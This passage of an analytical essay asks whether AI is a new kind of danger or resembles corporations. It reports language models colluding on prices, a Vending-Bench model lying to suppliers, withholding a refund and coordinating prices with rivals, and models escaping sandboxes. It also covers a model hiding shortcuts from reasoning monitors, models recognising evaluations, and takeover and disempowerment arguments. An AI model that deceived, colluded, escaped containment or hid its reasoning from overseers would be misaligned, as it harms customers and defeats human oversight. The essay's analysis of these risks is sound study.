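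Each unit cost 1 to make. Two firms that each set the most profitable price given the other's current price would both charge 1.47, while a single owner of both would charge 1.92. When the instructions only repeated that profit was what mattered, the copies earned nearly as much as a monopolist would and sometimes charged more. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between 1.47 and 1.92.

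Changing a few phrases therefore reduced the problem but did not remove it. Fish and colleagues next told the model that profit now is better than profit later, which should tempt a rational seller to undercut its rivals. The average price hardly moved. In February 2026, a much newer model, GPT-5.2, still set an average price of 1.79 under the instructions that stressed only profit.

Trying to avoid a price war seems to be part of the explanation. The researchers rewound the simulation, replaced one copy's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and found that the copy then set higher prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars, so there must be other causes too. Skilled human managers may behave similarly. Fish and colleagues cite research in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with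 weaker skills started more price wars.

In this experiment the instructions set the profit goal, and the model supplied the method. Competition between users might restrain it a little. A copy with the undercutting wording earned more than a rival copy with the profit-only wording, so a merchant who compared results would have a reason to switch to the undercutting wording. But if both merchants switched, they would still end up at about 1.69.

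Forbidding collusion may not help much. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models decided how much of several goods to produce. A written rule against collusion made no reliable difference. Changing what was profitable worked better, as it does with companies. Automatic penalties for signs of coordination cut the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%.

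### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by putting it in charge of small businesses, gives models more freedom. In its original simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model orders stock for a vending machine, sets the prices and pays a daily fee. Early models were too erratic to maximize anything for long. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they arrived, failed to stock the machine, and announced by email that the business was closing. When the fees continued, it sent an emergency complaint about unauthorised charges.

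A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 could run the machine profitably for a simulated year. Andon Labs described the model's methods in a February 2026 blog post, "Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench". The model promised a customer a refund but kept the money. It lied to suppliers to get better prices. In a version with several competing machines, it emailed its rivals to propose common prices, and they raised their prices.

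The model had extreme instructions to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. Some of its notes also suggested that it had recognised the business as a simulation, so it might have treated real customers better. An earlier Claude model had the opposite fault when it was told to run a real shop in Anthropic's office at a profit in 2025. It gave discounts to people who asked, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and lost money. Its training to be helpful seems to have outweighed its instructions to make a profit.

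Developers can evidently push a model either way, and the tests they use may push it towards profit. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that simulations of this kind judge a model mainly by how much money it makes. A developer who trained models to do well on them would reward every lie that made money, much as El and Zou did.

Models pursued profit in these experiments only when a person had set a commercial goal or reward. The experiments support a limited form of the amplification claim, because models given such goals sometimes found dishonest or anticompetitive ways to meet them. Whether developers train models to refuse such methods depends partly on what the developers are trying to maximize.

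### Can a company tie its own hands?

Stockholders normally control a company by electing its directors, removing them, and holding them to their legal duties. Many companies also pay directors in shares, as Anthropic notes in explaining why it wanted a different arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to weaken the pressure this puts on directors to seek profit.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take money from investors, whose returns were capped, and left the nonprofit's board in charge. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to put its mission before money, but it couldn't make employees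 stay. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a high price, though loyalty to Altman may have mattered as much.

OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated mission and the interests of people the company affects alongside stockholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The restructuring also removed the cap on returns. The Foundation still appoints the directors and can remove them. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, which is a stronger duty than directors of most public benefit corporations have. But almost the same people sat on both boards at the start, and most of the Foundation's wealth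 is now in shares of the company it oversees.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the company's main addition to that structure, a trust whose special class of shares lets it choose some of the directors and eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. This protects the board from investors better than a mission statement would, but a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

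Neither structure protects a company from its competitors. In the earlier research on takeover laws, managers who were safe from their stockholders became less profit-minded mainly in industries with little competition. An AI developer that falls behind can lose its customers and researchers, no matter who appoints its directors.

### Anthropic's commitments and OpenAI's pauses

Anthropic's finances show how strong the pressure is. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter" (November 2026). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for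 computing and infrastructure.

That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would come to $89.5 billion a year. If revenue grew by 47% in a quarter again, it would reach $100 billion a year, which would cover the payments but leave little for salaries. Anthropic might be able to renegotiate some contracts or resell some of the computing power. Otherwise it has taken on a growth imperative of its own, because it must pay these bills whatever its trustees decide.

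Yet OpenAI, which is under similar pressure, stopped some of its most important work twice in 2026. In August, it shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. On 20 September, a research model escaped through a gap in network filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training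 now runs without live internet access.

These pauses are evidence against the idea that an AI company can never put safety before speed. But they were short, and both followed a failure that could have harmed OpenAI. A company interested only in profit might do the same, just as an airline grounds a plane with a cracked wing. A pause may also be less of a sacrifice than it seems, because chips that aren't training models may be able to serve customers. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The hold on the largest run and the new monitoring are probably better signs of restraint. OpenAI put the computing overhead of the monitoring at 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety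 monitoring*.

### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Anthropic did not join OpenAI's slowdown in August. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had argued days earlier that its safeguards were good enough to make a pause unnecessary, and it had a 186-page risk report to support this. Anthropic may have been right, but a company has less reason to pause for long when its rival keeps going. In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies had signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

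Suppose two AI companies share a market worth 100 in profit. If both move at the same speed, each gets 50. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 80 and the other gets 20. If either company races, it also creates a risk of an accident that would hurt both. The table shows a company's expected profit if this risk costs each company 20 or 40.

| This company | Its rival | Result if the risk costs 20 | Result if the risk costs 40 |
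|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 50 | 50 |
| Races | Slows | 60 | 40 |
| Slows | Races | 0 | −20 |
| Races | Races | 30 | 10 |

Whichever figure is right, both companies do better if both slow down, and neither wants to slow down alone. If the risk costs 20, a company gains by racing even when its rival has slowed down, so a promise to slow down is worthless unless somebody can enforce it. Enforcement isn't needed if the risk costs 40, because each company would rather slow down as long as its rival does too, and needs only good evidence of what the rival is doing.

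People who say that every developer would slow down if the others did are assuming something like the higher cost. But companies may disagree about the danger, and a single company that puts the cost at 20 is enough to restart the race. The table also counts only harm to the two companies. An accident might do far more harm to everyone else, but as with the factory's pollution, that harm wouldn't change what either company finds profitable.

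### Is it legal to slow down together?

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development for the sake of safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly welcomed it the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, which gives subscribers less for their money.

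The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals replace individual responsibility with collective restraint. Their position leaves OpenAI free to pause training alone, as it did that month, but rules out the agreement with rivals that would make a longer pause feasible.

Plaintiffs in a competition case have to prove that there was an agreement, and public endorsements of an idea by several executives are weak evidence of one. If plaintiffs do prove it, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that competition law doesn't allow a defence based on the claim that competition itself is harmful. Common standards for testing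 models would probably be easier to defend than an agreed limit on the pace of development.

This strictness is justified, because a slowdown would let AI companies spend less on computing while still charging the same for subscriptions, so a cartel might make the same proposal as a group of worried scientists. But the law forbids agreements, and firms that merely watch and match each other's prices generally haven't made one. Oddly, then, the two copies of GPT-4 that kept prices high might have been within the law, while an open promise between AI companies to train new models more slowly might break it.

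The threat of a lawsuit could also stop companies from talking at all. In the case with a risk penalty of 40, they could escape the trap by showing each other what they were doing, but a cautious antitrust lawyer would advise against that. Amodei anticipated this problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety discussions. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

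A law that limited every developer would remove the need for an agreement, as treaties and regulations have done in other industries, and the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for such a law. It would not cover developers in other countries unless their governments joined in. Neither an exemption nor a law looked likely in September. Huamani reports that President Trump rejected calls for regulation, and that the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption.

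## Is a superhuman AI a different kind of danger from a corporation?

If a race between AI companies ends in an accident, the damage will depend on what they were building. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would most likely kill everyone. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hagens published a long conversation with Soares on the podcast he hosts, The Great Simplification, in December 2025.

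Soares expects training to give a superhuman AI objectives that nobody intended, and he thinks it could achieve most objectives better by transforming the world. People can live only in a narrow range of conditions, so most transformations would kill them. He doesn't expect the AI to hate anyone. It would kill people much as builders kill ants when they put up a skyscraper.

Hagens said he was already worried about AI because of lost jobs, political polarisation, military uses and electricity demand, all of which fit the amplification claim. But he called extinction "a different class" of problem. Later in the conversation he said he was beginning to see parallels between the superorganism and the process Soares described, and two months afterwards he was calling AI the superorganism's cognitive layer. So Hagens thinks AI strengthens the existing economy, but he doesn't hold the strongest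 form of the amplification claim, that AI brings no new kind of risk.

He may have meant only that extinction is worse than unemployment. Ordinary governments could also kill billions of people by starting a nuclear war. AI would be a new kind of danger only if it were dangerous for reasons that don't apply to a company.

### Has superintelligence existed for thousands of years?

The economist Glen Weyl said in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. This is hard to deny of organised groups, since kingdoms and temples could do things that no single person could plan or carry out.

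Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, summarised in the reading group post *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best at jobs they can split up and do in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't, just as people can do work that chimpanzees can't.

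Companies come closest to the collective form, but Bostrom's definition, quoted in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, requires a system to vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains. No existing company or civilisation could meet this definition, because it would have to outstrip itself. Weyl still has a point, because a Bronze Age scribe might well have said that today's world economy met it.

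People have survived thousands of years of kingdoms and companies, but this is weak evidence that they would survive a superintelligent machine, because kingdoms and companies were made up of people and needed at least some of them alive. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on Arbital, the reference site where Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking, uses the phrase "precedented therefore harmless" for the mistake of inferring safety from such precedents.

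### Can a crowd outthink one better mind?

Arbital uses Boeing, Stross's example of a company that works like an AI, to show that companies are good at jobs that thousands of people can divide up. It argues that a company the size of Microsoft would have lost to the world champion at the board game Go in 2010, because the other employees could have added little to the strongest player's game. By 2017 a single program could beat the best player in the world.

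Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argues in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* that groups become broadly capable without becoming much cleverer at any one thing. A team can choose the best of its members' ideas, but one of them has to think of it first.

We can estimate how much having more people helps a group. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve, and a group always recognises its best idea.

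| People in the group | Expected quality of the best idea, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Multiplying the number of people by a thousand raises the quality of their best idea by less than two standard deviations. A mind whose ideas were all six standard deviations above the human average would beat the best idea from a million people about 999 times in 1,000. But this comparison leaves out people's ability to build on earlier ideas, which is what groups do best. An engineer can use calculus without being clever enough to invent it, because Newton and Leibniz already did.

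Soares gave the example of a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Soares called the game close and acknowledged that Kasparov may have had an unfair advantage because he could read some of his opponents' discussions. But Soares said a million squirrels can't beat a human at chess, even though they have far more brain between them.

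The crowd played much better than most of its members could have alone, and nearly drew with Kasparov. The squirrels have no chance because none of them understands the game. Soares's argument therefore depends on how much more capable than people a superintelligence would be. If it were like Kasparov playing the crowd, humanity might be able to compete by working together, but if it were like a person playing squirrels, cooperation wouldn't help.

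Hagens accepted the point about groups because it matched his own experience. He said he has found that only a single mind can understand how subjects such as psychology, climate, debt and energy fit together, and that even a group of 50 experts on them cannot.

Scott Alexander argued in "Things That Are Not Superintelligences" (2015) that corporations and civilisations are not superintelligences. His *Superintelligence FAQ* suggests a scale of intelligence on which a flatworm scores 10, a rat 30, a chimpanzee 60, a village idiot 90, an average person 98 and Einstein 100. If that is roughly right, the differences between people are small, and an AI that reached the bottom of the human range could soon pass the top. The scale doesn't show how far above Einstein a mind could go, or how much the extra intelligence would help it.

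AI has now found some ideas that the best human specialists had missed. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", that an internal Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. But the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in "The Exponential Time Refutation" that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. So AI is not yet so far ahead that people can't improve on its work, at least in mathematics. A computer can check a proof, but it is harder to tell whether AI has better ideas than people about how to run a company or win a war.

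### Speed and copying

A company can divide up its work, but ten people can't think ten times as fast as one. Arbital notes that a company has no basic speed advantage over its employees, and it is often slower. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react at once, but only because the company spent months or years working out its procedures. The company as a whole can't think about the theft while it is happening.

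Computer components are about ten million times as fast as neurons, according to the same summary. Soares imagined AIs that think 10,000 times as fast as people. Such an AI would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes, and monthly board meetings would seem to it to be 800 years apart. This is an extreme form of Stross's argument about regulatory lag. He thought that argument followed from comparing AI with companies, so great speed alone doesn't prove him wrong.

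AI in late 2026 is much slower than that. Language models write far faster than people, but they often have to wait for experiments and people. In October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet".

Copying has already made a bigger difference. A company that needs 10,000 more engineers has to find them, train them and persuade them to cooperate. A developer with enough computers can run 10,000 copies of a model that have the same skills from the start. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. If each agent did only as much in an hour as a mathematician, together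 they did 440 years of full-time work in less than four days.

The source of the main idea is less clear. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the agents were more like Boeing's engineers, working out the details of an idea somebody else supplied.

A team like this is hard to classify as either an AI or an organisation. It divides up work, combines the results and acts on a shared goal, so it could meet List's conditions for a group agent. It may also share some of the weaknesses of groups. The numbers in the table depend on people having different ideas, and copies of one model may think much alike. Ten thousand copies could therefore do very well on a task that divides into parts, but little better than one copy on a task that needs a single insight.

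Copies of the same AI also don't always work for the same side. For example, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms. The worry is that copies might share an aim from their training that overrides their instructions.

### Employees who refuse

A company would need its employees' help to do something monstrous. Arbital points out that even tobacco companies consist of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. Managers also have interests of their own, including staying out of prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the shareholders might gain, but the people who arranged it would take most of the risk.

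Suppose a company needs 500 employees to help with a secret crime, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that all 500 go along with it is about 0.7%. If the company instead uses 500 copies of an AI model that all behave alike, and there is a 1% chance that the model would refuse, the chance that they all help is 99%.

Real cases fall in between. Employees don't decide independently, because they watch what their colleagues do and many want to keep their jobs. Tobacco companies found plenty of people willing to help them mislead smokers. Copies of a model see different information and don't always give the same answer. Copying can also help, because a model trained to refuse to take part in fraud will refuse at every company that uses it. But then a lot depends on one training process, and a company that replaced its staff with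 a more obedient model would lose the check that refusals provide, even if the model had no aims of its own.

People can still switch AI systems off. OpenAI wrote in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A company's directors can't stop thousands of employees that quickly. But someone has to notice a problem with the model before ordering it to halt.

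AI also depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Hagens told Soares that he found it hard to imagine an AI keeping supply chains running across six continents while international cooperation broke down. Soares said he would welcome a shortage that slowed AI down, but didn't expect to be saved by one. A human brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb, so more efficient AI must be possible, and companies already say they want robots that can mine metal and build more robots. Hagens objected that replacing people in millions of specialised jobs would take time. He is surely right, but that doesn't show that AI could never do without people.

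### Where the goal comes from

Soares divides the problem of getting good results from AI into three questions. Are the people in charge trying to do something good? If so, do they know what to ask for? And if they do, can they build an AI that does it?

Chiang's obedient AI, which does harm because a company tells it to, raises only the first question, which the factory owner raises too. Soares thinks we would be much better off with that problem than with our actual one, which is that developers can't reliably make an AI want what they ask for.

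Soares's main evidence comes from evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but didn't make them care about doing so. People care about things that used to go along with having children, such as sex and status, and they invented birth control. Training an AI is similar in that an automatic process adjusts perhaps a trillion numbers until the model does well at its tasks, and nobody can tell from the numbers what aims it ends up with. Soares thinks this is why a chatbot may say that encouraging a teenager to kill himself would be wrong, yet do it at the end of a long conversation. He believes training for helpfulness gave it a drive towards kinds of response that usually go along with being helpful.

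Hagens should find this familiar, because his own theory begins with people seeking the feelings that went with their ancestors' success. But evolution only selected genes, whereas developers can test a model, see what went wrong and train it again. Soares himself says the comparison needs care.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares an AI's reward system to an incomplete contract. Like an employment contract, it can't cover every situation, so with AI agents "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". When a contract doesn't cover a situation, a court can decide what the parties should have done, and most employees have a fair idea of what their employer would want. Employers can't see into their employees' minds, but they know people generally like money and dislike prison. We have much less reason to assume we know what an AI would like.

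"Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts mentioned in its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, although nobody had asked it to hide anything. The problem is not new, since a manager who punished employees for admitting to shortcuts would probably get the same result.

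### Is AI another market or bureaucracy?

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think it is misleading to compare AI with a mind, and compare it instead with markets and bureaucracies. A market price sums up what buyers need to know, as in Hayek's example of tin, and a government reduces millions of complicated lives to a few categories on a form. In their view, a language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of writing.

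The title of Farrell's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) comes from a popular drawing of a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, behind a smiling mask. Lovecraft's shoggoths rebelled against their makers. Farrell replied that markets, bureaucracies and even democracies are shoggoths too. They are vast, hard to understand and able to ruin people's lives, but they aren't intelligent and make no choices for themselves. He thought a language model was a baby shoggoth by comparison. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) called the debate about large models as intelligent agents misconceived.

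Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to do harm mainly by changing who has power. Their paper *AI as Social Technology* (Knight Institute, 2026) gives an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators bought good grain and added just enough poor grain for the mixture to keep the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical. An AI that summarises job applications or medical records could favour some people over others in the same way.

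This is a good account of one set of dangers, but it doesn't rule out the one that worries Soares. Farrell and Shalizi say that language models aren't optimizers, because the optimizing happens during training, and that models become less coherent the longer they reason. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites experiments that suggest otherwise, in which models made choices as consistently as the idealized people in economics textbooks, though the models had been trained on those textbooks. Even if a model isn't an optimizer, a system built around it can be. Agents that keep trying different proofs until a computer accepts one are moving towards a target and recovering from failure, as Flint's definition requires.

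Their paper also says that language models produce text that loosely approximates human reasoning. That already understated what the models could do in May 2026, and the proofs of that autumn made it untenable. Their argument about bureaucracy has held up better. Officials constantly have to weigh things that have no common measure, such as helping the unemployed now against reviving the economy sooner, and no computer can check whether they got the balance right.

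### Is AI an ordinary agency problem?

The economist Robin Hanson compares AI with an employee rather than a market. Economists have long studied how a principal, such as an owner, can get an agent, such as a manager, to act in the principal's interest. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argued that nothing he knew of in this research suggests that a clever agent will bring about an "agency apocalypse". Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so as clever as they could be, yet the principal's losses in these models are still modest.

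Suppose an owner hires an agent for a project that will bring in 100 if it succeeds. The chance of success is 80% if the agent works hard and 40% if it doesn't, and hard work costs the agent 4. The owner can't watch the agent, so she offers a bonus for success. Hard work raises the agent's chance of getting the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least 10 to make up for the cost of 4. With a bonus of 10, the agent receives 8 on average for work that costs it 4. The extra 4 is all the owner loses by being unable to watch, and it lowers her expected profit from 76 to 72. A cleverer agent couldn't get more, since this one already makes the best choice available.

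The result changes if the agent can also try to steal the owner's other assets, which are worth 1,000. If it fails, it pays a penalty of 200. Honest work is worth 4 to the agent, so it will prefer to steal if its chance of success is above 17%. The owner loses 4 if that chance is 10%, but at 20% the agent will try to steal and she risks losing everything.

Whether Hanson is right therefore depends on whether greater ability helps an agent escape punishment. Stuart Armstrong objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that we can't count on our institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the research in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and found that it doesn't settle the matter, because most of its models assume that someone can enforce the contract and few include an agent far more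 capable than its principal.

Hanson gave another reason for patience in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said it was too early to put much effort into the problem because people would know more about it later. That was reasonable then, but it no longer justifies waiting, because developers now have powerful agents to study.

### What each side would have to show

Soares and Yudkowsky would have to show that AI can outplan people when no computer can check the answer and opponents are trying to stop it. Successes in mathematics don't show this. Soares and Yudkowsky would also need evidence that an aim acquired in training can persist across tasks and appear in many copies of an AI, whatever instructions the copies are given. According to CSIS, studies had not shown a dangerous aim of this kind in any deployed frontier model. Waiting for a complete demonstration would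 be unwise, since by Soares and Yudkowsky's account the demonstration itself might be fatal.

Hanson, Farrell and Shalizi would have to show that the ways we control companies and employees keep working as what we control becomes more capable. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* asks whether any method of controlling an institution has this property, or whether control always means making the institution less clever. Courts and auditors have some success with companies much larger than themselves, partly because they can question employees and read internal documents, and partly because a company's plans are never far beyond what a clever outsider could understand.

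Inspection is already becoming harder with AI. Soares told Hagens that models had begun to notice when they were in a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may behave just as well when nobody is testing it, but testers learn little about its usual behaviour if it can recognise their tests.

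## What happens if companies and governments no longer need people?

Soares's argument depends on AI acquiring aims that nobody gave it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future even if every AI did what its owner asked. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because none of them could run without people. AI that replaced workers, soldiers and officials would end that dependence.

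People keep these systems serving human interests partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. They also do it without trying, because a company needs staff who turn up and a king needs soldiers who will fight. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

Suppose the people downstream from the polluting factory also work there. The owner cares only about profit but can't poison them too badly, because sick workers produce less and angry ones quit. If machines take over their jobs, the owner can pollute as much as the law allows. The owner's goal hasn't changed, so in one sense AI has only strengthened an old optimizer. But the workers have lost a protection they would have kept if the factory had merely become more efficient, so amplifying an optimizer could also change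 the kind of problem it poses.

### Wages in a growing economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share, the part of income that goes to workers, at about 60%. Most of the economy therefore involves people making things for other people. If AI doubled output while labour's share fell from 60% to 10%, workers' total income would fall by two-thirds.

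| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 10% |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 180 |

If output doubles from 100 to 200 while labour's share of it falls from 60% to 10%, wages fall from 60 to 20. Workers would keep their old pay if labour's share fell only to 30%. At 10%, output would have to reach 600 to bring wages back to 60. A 22% tax on the owners' income of 180 would replace the lost 40 and leave the owners with 140, but it would be hard to ensure that someone could still collect it.

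If all the owners are human, this is extreme inequality between people, but humanity as a whole hasn't lost control. Kulveit and colleagues expect humanity to lose control as AI takes over decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers, because owners who insist on checking every decision will lose business to those who don't. Scott Alexander, who mocked Chiang's essay in 2018, had written in 2016 about automated companies that trade mainly with one another. For example, a mine could sell ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a robot maker, which sells robots to the mine.

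Competition might favour companies like these. Suppose two investment funds start at the same size and both earn 8% a year. One pays its human owners 3% a year to live on and grows by 5%, while the other reinvests everything. After 50 years, the second is about four times as large as the first. This assumes that the second fund can keep finding profitable investments, which may be difficult if fewer and fewer people can afford to buy anything.

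In the milder outcome, people live well, perhaps better than now, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so food and housing become unaffordable, though entertainment may be almost free.

Firms have reasons to replace people before AI is better at everything. An employer has to pay payroll taxes and a minimum wage for a person but not for software. Students may also avoid careers they expect AI to take over, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people to hire and another reason to automate.

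### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for taxes and soldiers, and that government became more responsive partly because of those bargains. If the government in the example taxes all income at 30%, it collects 30 before the change, including 18 from wages. Afterwards it collects 60, including only 6 from wages. A general strike that would once have cost the government more than half its revenue might now cost it a tenth.

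Governments also need people who will carry out their orders. In October 1989 East German security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march without firing on them, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. A developer could train military AI to refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government that feared such refusals would buy from another developer. AI could also help the police find the organisers before anyone marched.

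### Are AI-rich states like oil-rich ones?

Political scientists call a government a rentier state if it lives on oil revenue or similar income instead of taxing its citizens. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Drago and Laine, uses the rentier state as its main comparison. The title adapts "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be poor and badly governed. Drago and Laine argue that AI able to do all work would "remove the need for regular people in our economy". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), they ask what happens if AI becomes the main factor of production and states and companies have less reason to invest in people.

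Research on oil gives the comparison some support. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic. They tended to tax lightly and spend heavily on favours and security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that these countries might have been undemocratic even without oil. They followed countries over time, some back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies that had kept much of the profit.

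If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect on democracy depends on who receives the money from AI. The profits now go mainly to private companies, which makes those companies powerful, but governments still need taxpayers. A state that owned its AI industry, or lived on taxes from it, would be more like an oil monarchy. Unfortunately, taxing AI's owners to support everyone else would move a country in that direction.

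Oil seems mainly to have helped dictators stay in power, and established democracies have usually coped with it. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the oil money in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. This suggests that countries should decide who will share in AI's profits before those profits become enormous.

AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because even an oil monarchy needs police officers and construction workers. Still, Qatar and Kuwait give their citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs even though they have little say in politics. So rulers may look after people they don't need. But they choose whom to include, and most people in both countries are foreigners who get far less.

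### Can a culture do without people?

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture, including beliefs and customs as well as art. Some ideas spread even though they harm the people who hold them. The harm has limits because an idea needs living people to pass it on. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex even within marriage, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. A doctrine could do more damage without dying out if AI systems could preserve and spread it.

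Their best example so far is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, will behave much like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The character has spread between AI systems without being useful to anyone, but it spread because people found it entertaining, so it is weak evidence for a culture that no longer depends on people.

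The argument about culture is the most speculative of the three. A song that nobody enjoys won't earn much while people still pay for music. Kulveit and colleagues describe the milder outcome more believably when they compare humanity's future to the present position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their peoples have little influence over the countries they live in.

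### When one system has to correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the ways companies, governments and the public influence one another don't favour human interests in particular. Voters can regulate a company and journalists can expose a minister, but tobacco companies also spent decades using their profits to influence governments and public opinion.

Trying to fix one system can also put more strain on another. If the government made up the 40 that workers lost, two-thirds of their income would come from the state, which would no longer rely much on their taxes. Workers would then risk more by opposing the government. They could demand more direct democracy, but policy would then depend more on public opinion, which AI companies might by then be shaping. If the government regulated that influence, it would gain power over what people read.

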